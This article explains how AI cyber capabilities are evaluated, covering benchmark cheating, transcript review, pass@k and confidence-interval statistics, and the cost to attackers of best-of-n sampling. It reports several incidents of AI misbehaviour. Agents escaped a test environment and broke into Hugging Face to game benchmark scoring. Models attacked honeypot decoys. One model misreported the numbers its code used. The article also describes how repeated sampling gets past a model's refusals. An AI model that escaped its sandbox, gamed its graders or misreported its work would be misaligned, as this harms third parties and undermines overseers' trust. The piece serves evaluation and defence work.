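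SEC-bench Pro asks models to find flaws in JavaScript engines and submit a small program that triggers each one. Its public grader runs that program on versions of the engine with and without the fix, but OpenAI found that this couldn't reliably establish whether the program triggered the intended flaw or another one. The grader may therefore credit the wrong flaw or reject a correct answer. OpenAI added a second AI agent that reads the record of the attempt and checks whether repairing the relevant source files stops the program from working, and sent the improvement to the benchmark's maintainer.

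### When the cheating is itself dangerous

An evaluator is right to mark a cheated attempt as a failure, but may then overlook the most important thing the model did. GPT-4o took the CVE-Bench server offline without exploiting the flaw in it, which would be enough for an attacker who wanted to bring a website down.

A far more serious case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether models can turn known flaws into working exploits. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI (2026), they were looking for the solutions to the test. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*,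 reports that about 700 agents, each a separate run of a model, joined the attack, most commonly to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked so that they could trick it.

Any flags the agents obtained this way would not be evidence of whether they could exploit the flaws in their assigned tasks. But the break-in was better evidence about real attacks than most test results, because Hugging Face is a working company with its own security team and no evaluator had planted a way in. OpenAI said the incident implied that the abilities models had shown in tests apply in real-world settings. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that AI safety experts took it as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity.

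The incident is strong evidence of what a large group of agents can do with a great deal of computing power, but it doesn't show that one of these models could do the same in an ordinary attempt. Hundreds of agents helped each other for days. The incident is much weaker evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol working alone, since Greenblatt attributes only about 5% of the activity to that model. The main model was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Hugging Face also detected the attack and stopped it.

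When a model cheats, an evaluator can record that it failed the assigned task and add a second entry for what it did instead, with the conditions and evidence for that result. Many cheats don't need the second entry because they take little skill, such as reading an answer from a configuration file.

A model can cheat less without being less capable. After the incident, OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added a honeypot, a decoy system that a model could attack instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the decoy in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In a separate experiment, OpenAI told Astra to attack the decoy and some of those attacks succeeded, so Astra had the ability but hadn't used it without being told to.

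### Checks that make one success credible

The obvious first step is to read the transcript. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes AISI's increasing use of transcripts to supplement success rates. METR uses keywords, AI models and manual checks to find suspicious attempts in its logs, and several people then review them. CAISI had too many logs for people to read them all, so it gave AI reviewers a list of the known ways to cheat on each benchmark, with examples, according to its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*. People then confirmed each case of successful cheating that CAISI reported. Such reviews also find broken tools and badly designed tasks, according to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*.

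In the earlier example, a model solved a hard task honestly in 1% of attempts and cheated successfully in 4%. If reviewers catch nine out of ten cheats and never reject an honest success, the share of accepted successes that are genuine rises from 20% to about 71%. That is a large improvement, but about 29% of accepted successes would still be cheats, which is more doubt than most people would accept for an important claim.

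Reviewers need to look at the model's commands and code as well as its explanations. In OpenAI's experiment with the decoy, some of Astra's successful attacks contained no written reasoning, but a monitor that could also see its actions caught all of them. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the researcher peralice (2026) at first thought an automatic grader had wrongly flagged Claude Fable 5.2 for cheating. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers its code used, and that the difference changed what the solution did. CyberScoop reports that AISI can currently detect cheating by combining human review with AI monitoring, but that future models may hide it better.

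Repeating an attempt helps rule out accidental successes. If the evaluator of the payroll task repeats it with nobody touching the machines, a second success can't be due to a colleague's hint or a server that happened to crash at the right moment. But a loophole in the test will still be there the second time. In CAISI's records, several models got past the same few CVE-Bench tasks without using the intended flaw, so repeated success, even by different models, can mean that the task is broken.

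The evaluator should therefore fix any loophole before repeating the test. CAISI also recommends stating clear rules in the prompt, but the effect of wording varies between models. When peralice told Fable 5.2 that a task was part of a benchmark measuring its behaviour, the share of attempts in which it took a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%.

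Reliably detecting a memorised answer requires a fresh target. Transcripts and repeated runs can miss one because the model may write the answer down without any sign of where it came from. In the payroll task, the evaluator could replace the wiki's known flaw with one that became public after the model's training data ends. The evaluator could also write new software and keep it private. SRE-Bench uses 19 such programs to test whether models can work out how software functions without its source code. Failure on a fresh target is less informative than success, since the new target may be harder or the model may succeed only occasionally.

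The remaining check is to test what the model produced. Someone who wasn't involved in the attempt can run the exploit on a clean copy of the target, without the model or its scaffold. If it works, they can repair the flaw it supposedly uses and run it again. An exploit that still works after the repair must depend on something else. The clean copy should also match the real product. After Astra first broke into a browser in one of OpenAI's tests, experts found that the test build lacked some of the released version's protections, so they had the model adapt its exploit to the official release.

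Confirming that a success was genuine is much harder in biology, where carrying out a model's plan could be dangerous. SecureBio tested a version of Astra with its refusals removed on a task about getting around biosecurity screening, and one response was the first it had seen earn full marks on both scoring criteria. SecureBio's experts found possible problems with that response's efficiency and reliability, and they couldn't say whether it would work in practice.

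## How often the model would succeed again

A genuine success doesn't show whether a model would take over the network nine times in ten or once in a thousand, because a model with either success rate could produce the same transcript. Evaluators need more attempts to tell the two rates apart, but on long tasks they often run only about ten.

### At least one success, or every attempt a success

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Pass^k is the probability that all *k* of them do. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the formulas are:

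pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

In the first formula, each attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^k.

The two numbers can be very different for the same model on the same task. Suppose a model has a 10% success rate and makes ten attempts. All ten fail about 35% of the time, so pass@10 is about 65%. Pass^10 is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion.

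Whether pass@k or pass^k is the relevant measure depends on who needs to succeed. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with automated attackers that tried to talk the model into giving harmful help. For a budget of *n* attacks, the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them, which is pass^k applied to the defender. A model that resists 99% of independent attacks would resist a hundred in a row only about 37% of the time. The attackers' pass@100, the chance that at least one of the hundred attacks works, would be about 63%.

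The formulas apply only if the attempts are independent. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, treat each attempt as an independent draw with a fixed success rate. They note that this excludes methods in which the model uses the results of earlier attempts, such as repairing code after reading its error messages. The invented payroll task meets the condition, since the evaluator resets the network each time and the model keeps no record of earlier attempts.

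Evaluators have to estimate pass@k from *n* attempts with *c* successes. The obvious method, putting the observed rate *c*/*n* into the formula, gives too low an answer on average. With a true rate of 10% and ten attempts, the evaluator will see no successes 35% of the time and estimate pass@10 as zero. One success gives the correct estimate of 65%, and two give 89%. The high estimates don't make up for the zeros because no estimate can go above 100%. Averaged over all possible results, the estimate is 49%.

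The standard unbiased estimator avoids this by counting groups of attempts:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* failures. The estimate is therefore the share of all groups of *k* attempts that contain at least one success. The model on the payroll task succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts. Those ten attempts can form 252 groups of five, and 56 of the groups contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 78%. The obvious method gives 67%.

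The same counting works for pass^k, where the estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded. One of the 45 possible pairs of payroll attempts contains two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is about 2%. Squaring the observed rate instead gives 4%, and this method overestimates pass^k on average.

An unbiased estimate is right on average, but a single one can still be badly wrong. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, every group of eight must include a success because only seven attempts failed, so the estimate of pass@8 is 100%. The estimator also needs at least *k* attempts, so estimating pass@100 from ten attempts requires further assumptions.

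### How little one success says about the rate

A confidence interval shows which success rates are reasonably compatible with a result. The lower end of the exact 95% interval is the success rate at which a result this good or better would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which a result this poor or worse would be equally rare. Over many evaluations, intervals built this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.

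| Successes | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval for *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 2.5% to 100% |
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 0.25% to 44.5% |
| 1 of 100 | 1% | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 6.7% to 65.2% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26.2% to 87.8% |
| 12 of 12 | 100% | 73.5% to 100% |

The top three rows each contain one success, and nearly all the difference between them comes from the failures. A single success with no failures rules out only rates below 2.5%. Adding 99 failures lowers the upper end of the range to about one in eighteen. A developer who publishes the transcript of a success without the number of attempts therefore leaves out most of the information about *p*.

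The uncertainty is even greater over a further set of attempts. After one success in ten, putting the two ends of the interval into the pass@k formula gives a chance of anywhere from 2.5% to 99.7% that another ten attempts would produce at least one success (pass@10).

These intervals cover only the randomness between attempts made under the same conditions. If a forgotten file lets the model into the payroll database every time, a hundred successes would give a narrow interval for its success rate with that file present, but wouldn't show how often it could get in without the file.

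### Chance and progress on AISI's cyber ranges

Claude Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, and the later checkpoint solved it in six of ten. The intervals for the two results overlap heavily, and chance could easily have produced the difference.

If the two checkpoints were equally good and the nine successes fell at random among the twenty attempts, one checkpoint would finish at least three successes ahead of the other about 37% of the time. Statisticians call this calculation Fisher's exact test, and they usually require a figure below 5% before ruling out chance.

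Results on the second range, Cooling Tower, make it more likely that the newer checkpoint is better. The range simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The earlier checkpoint failed to solve it, although AISI noted that the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. AISI later reported that the newer checkpoint solved the range in 3 of 10 attempts. If the earlier one also had ten attempts, the newer checkpoint leads by nine successes to three across both ranges. Randomly shuffling the successes within each range would give one checkpoint or the other a lead at least that large about 7% of the time, so the evidence of improvement is suggestive but still not conclusive.

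An evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60% needs a larger test, with more than forty attempts for each checkpoint. AISI also reports the average number of steps a model completes, which gives a failed attempt that reaches step 30 more credit than one that stops at step 5. But steps aren't equally hard, and a model can have a good average even if there is one step it almost never gets past.

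By summer 2026, more models had solved The Last Ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 solved the range in 1 of 10 attempts. Its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, planned to let anyone download it. Four closed models, which users can reach only through their developers, had already solved the range, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

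UK AISI and CAISI concluded from that one success that Kimi K3 is capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks by itself when someone directs it and gives it initial access. AISI had drawn almost the same conclusion about Mythos Preview from three successes. One genuine success is enough to show that the model can sometimes do this. But "capable" could describe any success rate in the interval, from one in 400 attempts to nearly one in two.

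The institutes also judged Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the leading American models. The solve counts alone give mixed support for this. Equally good models would produce a gap as large as 1 solve against 7 about 2% of the time, and one as large as 1 against 6 about 6% of the time. Average progress also supports the judgment, since Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the most capable American models reached step 28.5.

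The results on Zero Energy, published in December 2026, are the first from an AISI range that luck can't plausibly explain. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, so its success rate on that range is probably above 73.5%. A model that fails one time in five could still succeed 12 times in a row. The runs also don't show how often the model would succeed without the setup error that gave it a head start, because every run had the same error.

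GPT-6 Astra solved all 11 runs that finished. Thesis9 reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. Excluding that run is reasonable if the fault had nothing to do with how the attempt was going, but slower runs are more exposed to faults and may also be more likely to fail. Counting it as a failure would lower the bottom of the interval for the success rate from 71.5% to 61.5%. Neither Astra model failed a completed run, but GPT-6.2 Astra was faster. Constantin gives its median solve time as 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

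### Stopping when the model succeeds

The intervals above assume that the evaluator chose the number of attempts in advance. But people trying to show that a model can do something often stop at the first success. If that comes on the twentieth attempt, they may report a success rate of one in twenty.

That figure is too high on average, and much too high when successes are rare. Suppose the true rate is 1% and the evaluator reports 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of the first successful attempt. Across many evaluations, the average report is 4.65%, almost five times the true rate. For a true rate p, the average is p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p), where ln is the natural logarithm.

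A few very lucky evaluations cause most of the error. The true rate is 1%, so one evaluator in a hundred succeeds on the first attempt and reports 100%. Those reports alone add one percentage point to the average. The typical report is less misleading. About half of the evaluators succeed within 69 attempts, so the median report is about 1.4%. But early successes make better stories, so readers are more likely to hear about them.

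Fixing the number of attempts beforehand removes the problem. So does continuing until the second success and reporting 1/(*N* − 1), where *N* is now the total number of attempts. If the successes come at attempts 20 and 141, the estimated success rate is 1 in 140. Estimates made this way are correct on average, but each one is still very uncertain.

### Choosing which successes to report

A similar bias arises when an evaluator tries many tasks and then looks only at the ones the model solved. Suppose a model has a 1% success rate on each of 200 tasks and makes five attempts at each. It has a 4.9% chance of solving any given task at least once, so it will solve about ten. The evaluator could then truthfully report that the model solved ten tasks that no model had solved before, even though its success rate on each is 1%.

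Each of those ten tasks will probably show one success in five attempts, an observed rate of 20%, which is twenty times the true rate. If the evaluator gave the model five new attempts at each of the ten, the model would solve about 0.5 tasks on average and would have a 60% chance of solving none.

The results for each task can show whether a model succeeds occasionally on every task or reliably on a few. A model with a 1% success rate on every task will almost never solve the same task twice in five attempts. A model that reliably solves ten tasks and no others would solve each of those ten four or five times. To report the success rate on a task chosen because of its earlier results, an evaluator should make new attempts and count only those.

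Selection can also affect the reported speed and cost of a success. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest solve of Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and Constantin's headline uses the five-hour figure. Thesis9 points out that this was the best run. The median of the twelve runs took almost three times as long. The fastest time also tends to fall as evaluators make more runs, even when the model hasn't changed.

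### Scoring rules for a set of tasks

A benchmark score can depend as much on the rule for combining results from many tasks as on the model. GPT-6 Astra's 100% on ExploitBench came from the any-of-five rule. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 used the same benchmark but counted successes over 41 samples, apparently one for each flaw. By that count, the most capable models of July 2026 ran code of their choice on the target in 20 of the 41 samples (49%), and Kimi K3 did so in none.

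Astra's 100% is not directly comparable with that 49%. If a model succeeded 49% of the time on every flaw, counting a success on any of five attempts would raise its score to about 97% with no improvement in the model. The real increase would probably be smaller, because some flaws are much harder than others. Astra is also a newer model, but we can't tell from the two published figures how much of the gap comes from progress and how much from scoring.

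SRE-Bench, the test that withholds a program's source code, has both pass@1 and pass@4 scores, and comparing them shows how much extra attempts help. Suppose pass@1 is 25%. If the model has a one-in-four chance on every program, pass@4 will be 68%. If it always solves the same quarter of the programs and never solves the rest, pass@4 will stay at 25%. A small rise therefore means that the model mostly succeeds or fails consistently on each program.

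Irregular similarly reports that GPT-6 Astra solved nine out of ten scenarios, with an average success rate of 59%. Since the unsolved scenario contributed nothing, the average over the other nine must be about 66%. The model could have reached that average by solving each of the nine about two-thirds of the time, or by solving five every time and the other four in fewer than a quarter of attempts.

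Irregular reports that Astra solved 20 of the 22 shorter challenges (91%) at least once. It succeeded on every attempt at the challenges on attacking networks and finding flaws, but on only 52% of attempts at evasion, which tests whether a model can avoid being caught. Both unsolved challenges must therefore be in evasion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 51% on evasion, so the overall count doesn't show that this was the one area in which Astra had barely improved.

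AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports average success rates on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The 350 attempts are enough to estimate the average on those tasks to within about five percentage points. Estimates for individual tasks are much less precise. If a model succeeds once in five attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on that task runs from 0.5% to 72%.

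AISI also uses a reliability standard when it estimates the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. Its main figure is the length at which it expects a model to succeed 80% of the time, which is stricter than METR's 50%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, AISI estimated that length at 16 minutes.

### Counting tasks by reliability

*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that makes the reliability standard explicit. Cover@τ (tau) is the share of tasks on which a model's success rate is at least τ. Cover@0.2 counts tasks the model solves at least one time in five, and Cover@0.8 counts those it solves at least four times in five.

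In one comparison of two imaginary models, model A has a 50% success rate on every task, while model B always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With five attempts, A's pass rate rises to 97% and B's stays at 50%, which makes A look far better. Cover@0.2 also favours A, by 100% to 50%. But Cover@0.8 is 50% for B and zero for A, because A doesn't solve any task reliably.

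Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ:

pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) × Cover@τ dτ, with τ running from 0 to 1

When *k* = 1, the weights are equal, so pass@1 is the average of Cover@τ over all reliability levels. As *k* grows, the weight shifts towards low reliability, and at *k* = 10 about 89% of it falls on values of τ below 0.2. At very large *k*, pass@k measures little more than the share of tasks with a nonzero success rate.

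How often a model succeeds matters most when it can guess the answer. On a set of probability questions with only 30 possible answers, a model without special reasoning training got every question right at least once when it had 8,192 tries. The share of questions counted as solved fell quickly once Dragoi and colleagues required even modest reliability. The level of reliability required can also change which of two models looks better. On another set of maths tasks, models trained with methods called PPO and GSPO had average success rates of 18.4% and 18.0%. The PPO model had slightly more tasks with success rates above 20%, while the GSPO model had more above 80%.

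The objection that pass@k rewards guessing is weaker when the task is to write a long, exact exploit, because a model is unlikely to produce one by chance. Evaluators who use Cover@τ have to state τ, the success rate at which a task counts as solved, and for dangerous capabilities a low τ may be the right choice anyway.

It also needs many attempts on each task. In the example with 200 tasks and a 1% success rate, the ten tasks with one success in five attempts would all appear to meet the 20% standard, so the estimate of Cover@0.2 would be 5% when the true value is zero.

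### Why hard tasks slow the growth of pass@k

Putting a benchmark's average success rate into the pass@k formula correctly predicts the score with more attempts only if all the tasks are equally difficult for the model. Otherwise, the formula overestimates the improvement.

Suppose a model has a 50% success rate on half of its tasks and 1% on the rest, for an average of 25.5%. The formula predicts that the model will solve 95% of the tasks within ten attempts, but it will solve only 55%, made up of nearly all of the easier half and about a tenth of the harder half. After a hundred attempts it will have solved only 82%, because almost all the improvement after the first few attempts has to come from the harder tasks.

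Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in real data in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. Earlier researchers had found that average success rates improve with more attempts according to a power law, in which each tenfold increase in attempts reduces the remaining shortfall by about the same factor. This was puzzling because the chance of failing every attempt at a single task falls exponentially, which is much faster.

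The share of unsolved tasks falls slowly with more attempts because success rates vary widely between tasks, and enough of them are close to zero. For example, if success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the share of tasks still unsolved after *k* attempts is 1/(k + 1). That is about 9% after ten attempts, 1% after a hundred, and 0.1% after a thousand. A single task with a 50% success rate has about a 0.1% chance of remaining unsolved after only ten attempts.

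Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on 128 maths problems and on 159 harmful requests that attackers had repeatedly tried to get models to answer. The shortfall on each problem or request fell exponentially, while the average shortfall usually followed a power law. Llama 3 8B, a small model, was an exception because attackers got past its refusals on every request within the number of tries allowed, leaving no very resistant requests to slow the average's fall.

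Pass@k at large *k* is hard to estimate because it depends mostly on the tasks with the least data. If a model makes a hundred attempts at a task, it will usually fail every time whether its success rate is one in a thousand or one in a million. Kazdan and colleagues therefore estimate how success rates are distributed across the whole set of tasks. They assume that the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and choose the curve that best fits the counts of successes and attempts. They also make more attempts at the tasks that seem hardest, since telling a 25% rate from a 75% rate hardly affects a prediction about a thousand attempts.

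When Kazdan and colleagues compared predictions with the results of 10,000 real attempts per problem, their method was more accurate than fitting a straight line to the early results on a logarithmic scale. It still depends on the beta curve having the right shape near zero, where there is little evidence to check it.

### A Bayesian estimate of the next attempt

A distribution of success rates across similar tasks can also help with a single task, because a Bayesian evaluator can use it as her prior. The prior describes how plausible she finds each possible success rate before she sees the results. She then updates it on the results to get the posterior. Unlike a confidence interval, the posterior gives the probability that the model will succeed on the next attempt.

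In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues recommend this approach for comparing language models. They replace pass@k with an estimate of the underlying success rate and a credible interval, a range that contains the rate with a stated probability given the prior and the data. In simulations and on maths competition problems, their rankings stabilised with fewer attempts than rankings based on pass@k. The method can also handle graded results, such as the four milestones in the payroll task.

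The simplest prior treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After *c* successes in *n* attempts, the posterior mean is (c + 1)/(n + 2). One success in ten gives a 17% chance of success on the next attempt, with a 95% credible interval for the success rate of 2.3% to 41.3%. The chance of at least one success in the next ten attempts is 74%.

Hariri and colleagues show that this prior ranks models in the same order as their average success rates, but it also gives the uncertainty of each estimate. For the two Mythos Preview checkpoints on The Last Ones, the credible intervals are 11% to 61% and 31% to 83%. Hariri and colleagues treat a difference as meaningful only when such intervals don't overlap, and these do. The same calculation still gives a 90% probability that the later checkpoint has the higher success rate. That is compatible with the 37% from the earlier test,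 which is the probability that equally good checkpoints would produce a gap this large.

A Bayesian estimate of the model's success rate is the same whether the evaluator planned to make twenty attempts or stopped at the twentieth because it succeeded, provided that she records every attempt. The estimate can't correct for failures she leaves out, or for other tasks she tried and didn't mention.

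The main weakness is the choice of prior. After one success in one attempt, the even prior gives a 67% chance that the next attempt will also succeed. That seems far too confident for a task that no model had solved before. A more sceptical evaluator might begin as though she had already seen the model fail 18 times, which gives an expected success rate of 5%. After one success in one attempt, she would put the chance of success on the next attempt at 9.5%. After one success in ten attempts, she would put it at 6.7%, and the chance of at least one success in the next ten attempts at 45%.

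With so few attempts, much of the disagreement between the two evaluators comes from what they believed beforehand. More attempts reduce that disagreement. After 30 successes in 100 attempts, one evaluator would put the chance that the next attempt succeeds at 30% and the other at 26%.

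## When one success in many attempts is enough to cause harm

Few customers would pay for a model that completes a task once in a hundred attempts, but an attacker may be able to discard the 99 failures. Best-of-n sampling means producing *n* outputs and keeping the best, as judged by a test, a person or another model. It helps an attacker who can make many attempts, recognise a successful one and use it.

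### What the attacker needs

Suppose a criminal wants to take over the wiki server of the invented haulage company. Its old software has a known flaw, so he installs the same version on his own computer and has a model try to write an exploit for the flaw. A short script runs each exploit and checks whether it takes over his copy of the server. Each attempt costs him $1 and succeeds 1% of the time. He will need 100 attempts on average, and 300 would give him a 95% chance of at least one success.

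His plan relies on three conditions: attempts are cheap, failures have no consequences, and he can check for success. If each attempt cost $10,000, he would pay $1 million on average instead of $100. If he had to practise on the company's real server, someone might notice an early failure and update the software. Without the script, he would not know which three or so of his 300 programs worked.

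Heelan arrives at similar conditions in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, after an experiment with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Heelan gave agents built on these models a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter, and they wrote more than 40 different exploits across six scenarios. The exploits were easy to check because, in some scenarios, a program only had to wait for a network connection that QuickJS could never make in normal use. When an agent can search for a solution and verify it without human help, Heelan expects the main limit on an attack to be spending instead of skilled staff, especially if the search can happen offline. QuickJS is far simpler than the interpreters in Chrome and Firefox, though GPT-6 Astra has since written exploits for Chrome's interpreter.

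Repeated sampling can also get past a model's refusals. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small models without using tricks to get around their safety training. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the likeliest next token. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and its mistakes matter more with so many samples. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests that received only safe answers would be counted as having a harmful one.

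A person's failed attempts on a commercial model may attract attention and lower their success rate later. OpenAI, for example, trained Astra so that the company can make it more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

### Expected cost per success

Let *c* be the average cost of an attempt and *p* its chance of success. The attacker pays *c* for his first attempt. With probability 1 − *p* it fails, and he faces the same expected cost as before. The expected cost per success, *E*, therefore satisfies:

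E = c + (1 − p)E

Solving for *E* gives c/p. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes reporting this number alongside the success rate, and estimates it by dividing the total cost of all runs by the number of successful ones. Irregular gives results for an unnamed leading model on two of its cyber challenges:

| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost per run | Average cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
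|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting misused cryptography | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

Many criminals could afford either sum. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat a challenge as practically solved when the success rate is low but the cost of achieving a success is still manageable.

On the network challenge, the successful run accounts for less than 1% of the $965. The rest pays for about 23 failures, which each cost more because the model keeps working until it reaches a limit. If every successful run cost less than $10, an attacker could stop each attempt at $10 and bring the expected cost below $240. On harder tasks, stopping early could prevent the successes too, since models sometimes find a solution only late in a long run.

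Some attackers would pay much more than the average. On the cryptography challenge, half would succeed within 41 attempts, for about $156, but one in twenty would spend more than about $660. The average is also uncertain if it comes from only a few successes. For example, the network challenge's success rate may come from one success in 24 runs, which would give about 4.2%. If so, the 95% interval for that rate would run from about 0.1% to 21%, and the expected cost could be anywhere from $190 to $38,000.

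Quoting only the price of the successful run is much more misleading. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The run that found it cost less than $50, but they point out that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could have known which run would succeed. Their thousand runs cost just under $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen other findings, so an attacker satisfied with any of them would have paid a few hundred dollars for each.

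The cost also depends on the attacker. Irregular notes that a skilled group with its own tools may pay less than the evaluator did, while a beginner who can't reproduce the test set-up may pay more. Prices also fall, so a challenge that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year. Irregular suggests repeating the tests periodically or publishing token counts with the dollar figures. Live networks often have active defences that test networks lack, and these can make success more expensive as well as less likely. If a failed attempt could expose the attacker or close off his route, his chance of success on each attempt matters more than the cost.

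### Results that an attacker can reuse

The criminal's wiki exploit is reusable, since it should work on other servers running the same version, but moving through a company's network unnoticed has to succeed anew at every company.

This makes a large difference to someone with many targets. If a reusable exploit costs $224 to find, they pay that once, plus the small cost of running it on each target. If getting through a network costs $965 per success, getting through 100 costs $96,500.

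Irregular saw GPT-6 Astra find a previously unknown flaw in a widely used open-source database system and write an exploit that could run code on the server. The flaw was present in several release lines, including the newest, so one exploit might work against many organisations.

Carlini and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 try to exploit flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine. It succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Two exploits could be enough for an attacker, but only against people who hadn't yet installed the next version of Firefox, which fixed all of the flaws. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times. It was far more reliable, but that matters less to an attacker who needs only one exploit and can make several hundred attempts.

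A mathematical attack can last longer because designers have to change or abandon the method it breaks. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way of proving that a message or website is authentic, designed to withstand future quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Mythos Preview had found a much faster attack on it. One researcher worked with the model and occasionally guided it. The project took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

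HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an attack was possible if someone could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice, but they hadn't settled whether anyone could do this for HAWK. Mythos Preview found such a symmetry. The attack cuts HAWK's effective key size roughly in half, so the scheme would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers had thought. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the estimated work needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

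HAWK would be just as weak even if the model never found another attack. Anthropic published the method with demonstration code, so others can now use it without the model. Leiden University, where some of HAWK's designers work, also covers the weakness in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

Like the $50 figure for the OpenBSD run, the $100,000 covers only the attempt that succeeded. If only one such project in twenty succeeded, the expected cost per success would be $2 million, which an intelligence agency could still afford. Repeated attempts also helped within the project, which used several agents. One considered the key idea and rejected it as infeasible, but another pursued it and made it work.

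The discovery caused no direct harm because nobody was using HAWK to protect real communications. The larger keys also remain impractical to attack, and Anthropic had told the designers about the weakness in June. But an attacker who made the same discovery could have kept it secret until people relied on the scheme.

### Recognising the attempt that worked

Anthropic could check the HAWK attack by running it from start to finish. It couldn't do this with its other main result, an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Mythos Preview sped up the best attacks on this version by a factor of 200 to 800, but even the improved attack is far too slow to run. The model took a week to find it, and two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. If an attacker had 100 candidates like this and only one was right, checking them all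 would take one person around 16 years.

Flaws that corrupt a computer's memory are much easier to confirm, because existing tools detect the corruption when the program runs. Carlini and colleagues sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, and all of them were real.

Early work on repeated sampling showed the importance of checking answers. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a small model attempted a set of maths problems many times. It produced at least one right answer on 82.9% of the problems with 100 samples each, and on 98.44% with 10,000. But common ways of choosing an answer, such as taking the most frequent one, stopped improving after about 100 samples, so they missed right answers that the model had produced. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) argues that most fields have no reliable way to confirm that an answer is right.

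An unreliable check limits what repeated attempts can achieve. Suppose a model's outputs are right 1% of the time, and a check accepts every right output but also 1% of the wrong ones. Only about half of the accepted outputs will be right, however many the model produces. If the model is right 0.1% of the time, only about 9% of the accepted outputs will be right. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show that this limits accuracy no matter how much computing power is used. When they penalized wrong answers, the best number of attempts on their programming tasks was often below ten.

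That ceiling is less of a problem for an attacker who can safely try the accepted outputs on a copy of the target. If one in eleven works, he needs about eleven tries to find it. The ceiling matters much more if he has to act on an output without knowing whether it is right.

In biology, finding out whether an output works may take laboratory experiments. OpenAI retired a test that asked models to design DNA sequences, partly because it scored the designs using predictions from other AI models, and a good score didn't establish that a sequence would behave as predicted in a real experiment. Best-of-n sampling can make this problem worse, because the design with the highest score may rank first only because of an error in the prediction.

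A similar gap remains for the full-marks response that left SecureBio's experts uncertain. Generating a thousand more responses and keeping the one with the best score wouldn't resolve that uncertainty. A well-equipped laboratory could run experiments, but each one would add to the cost of an attempt. If each output cost $5, each experiment cost $2,000 and 1% of outputs worked, the expected cost per success would be $200,500, almost all of it for laboratory work.

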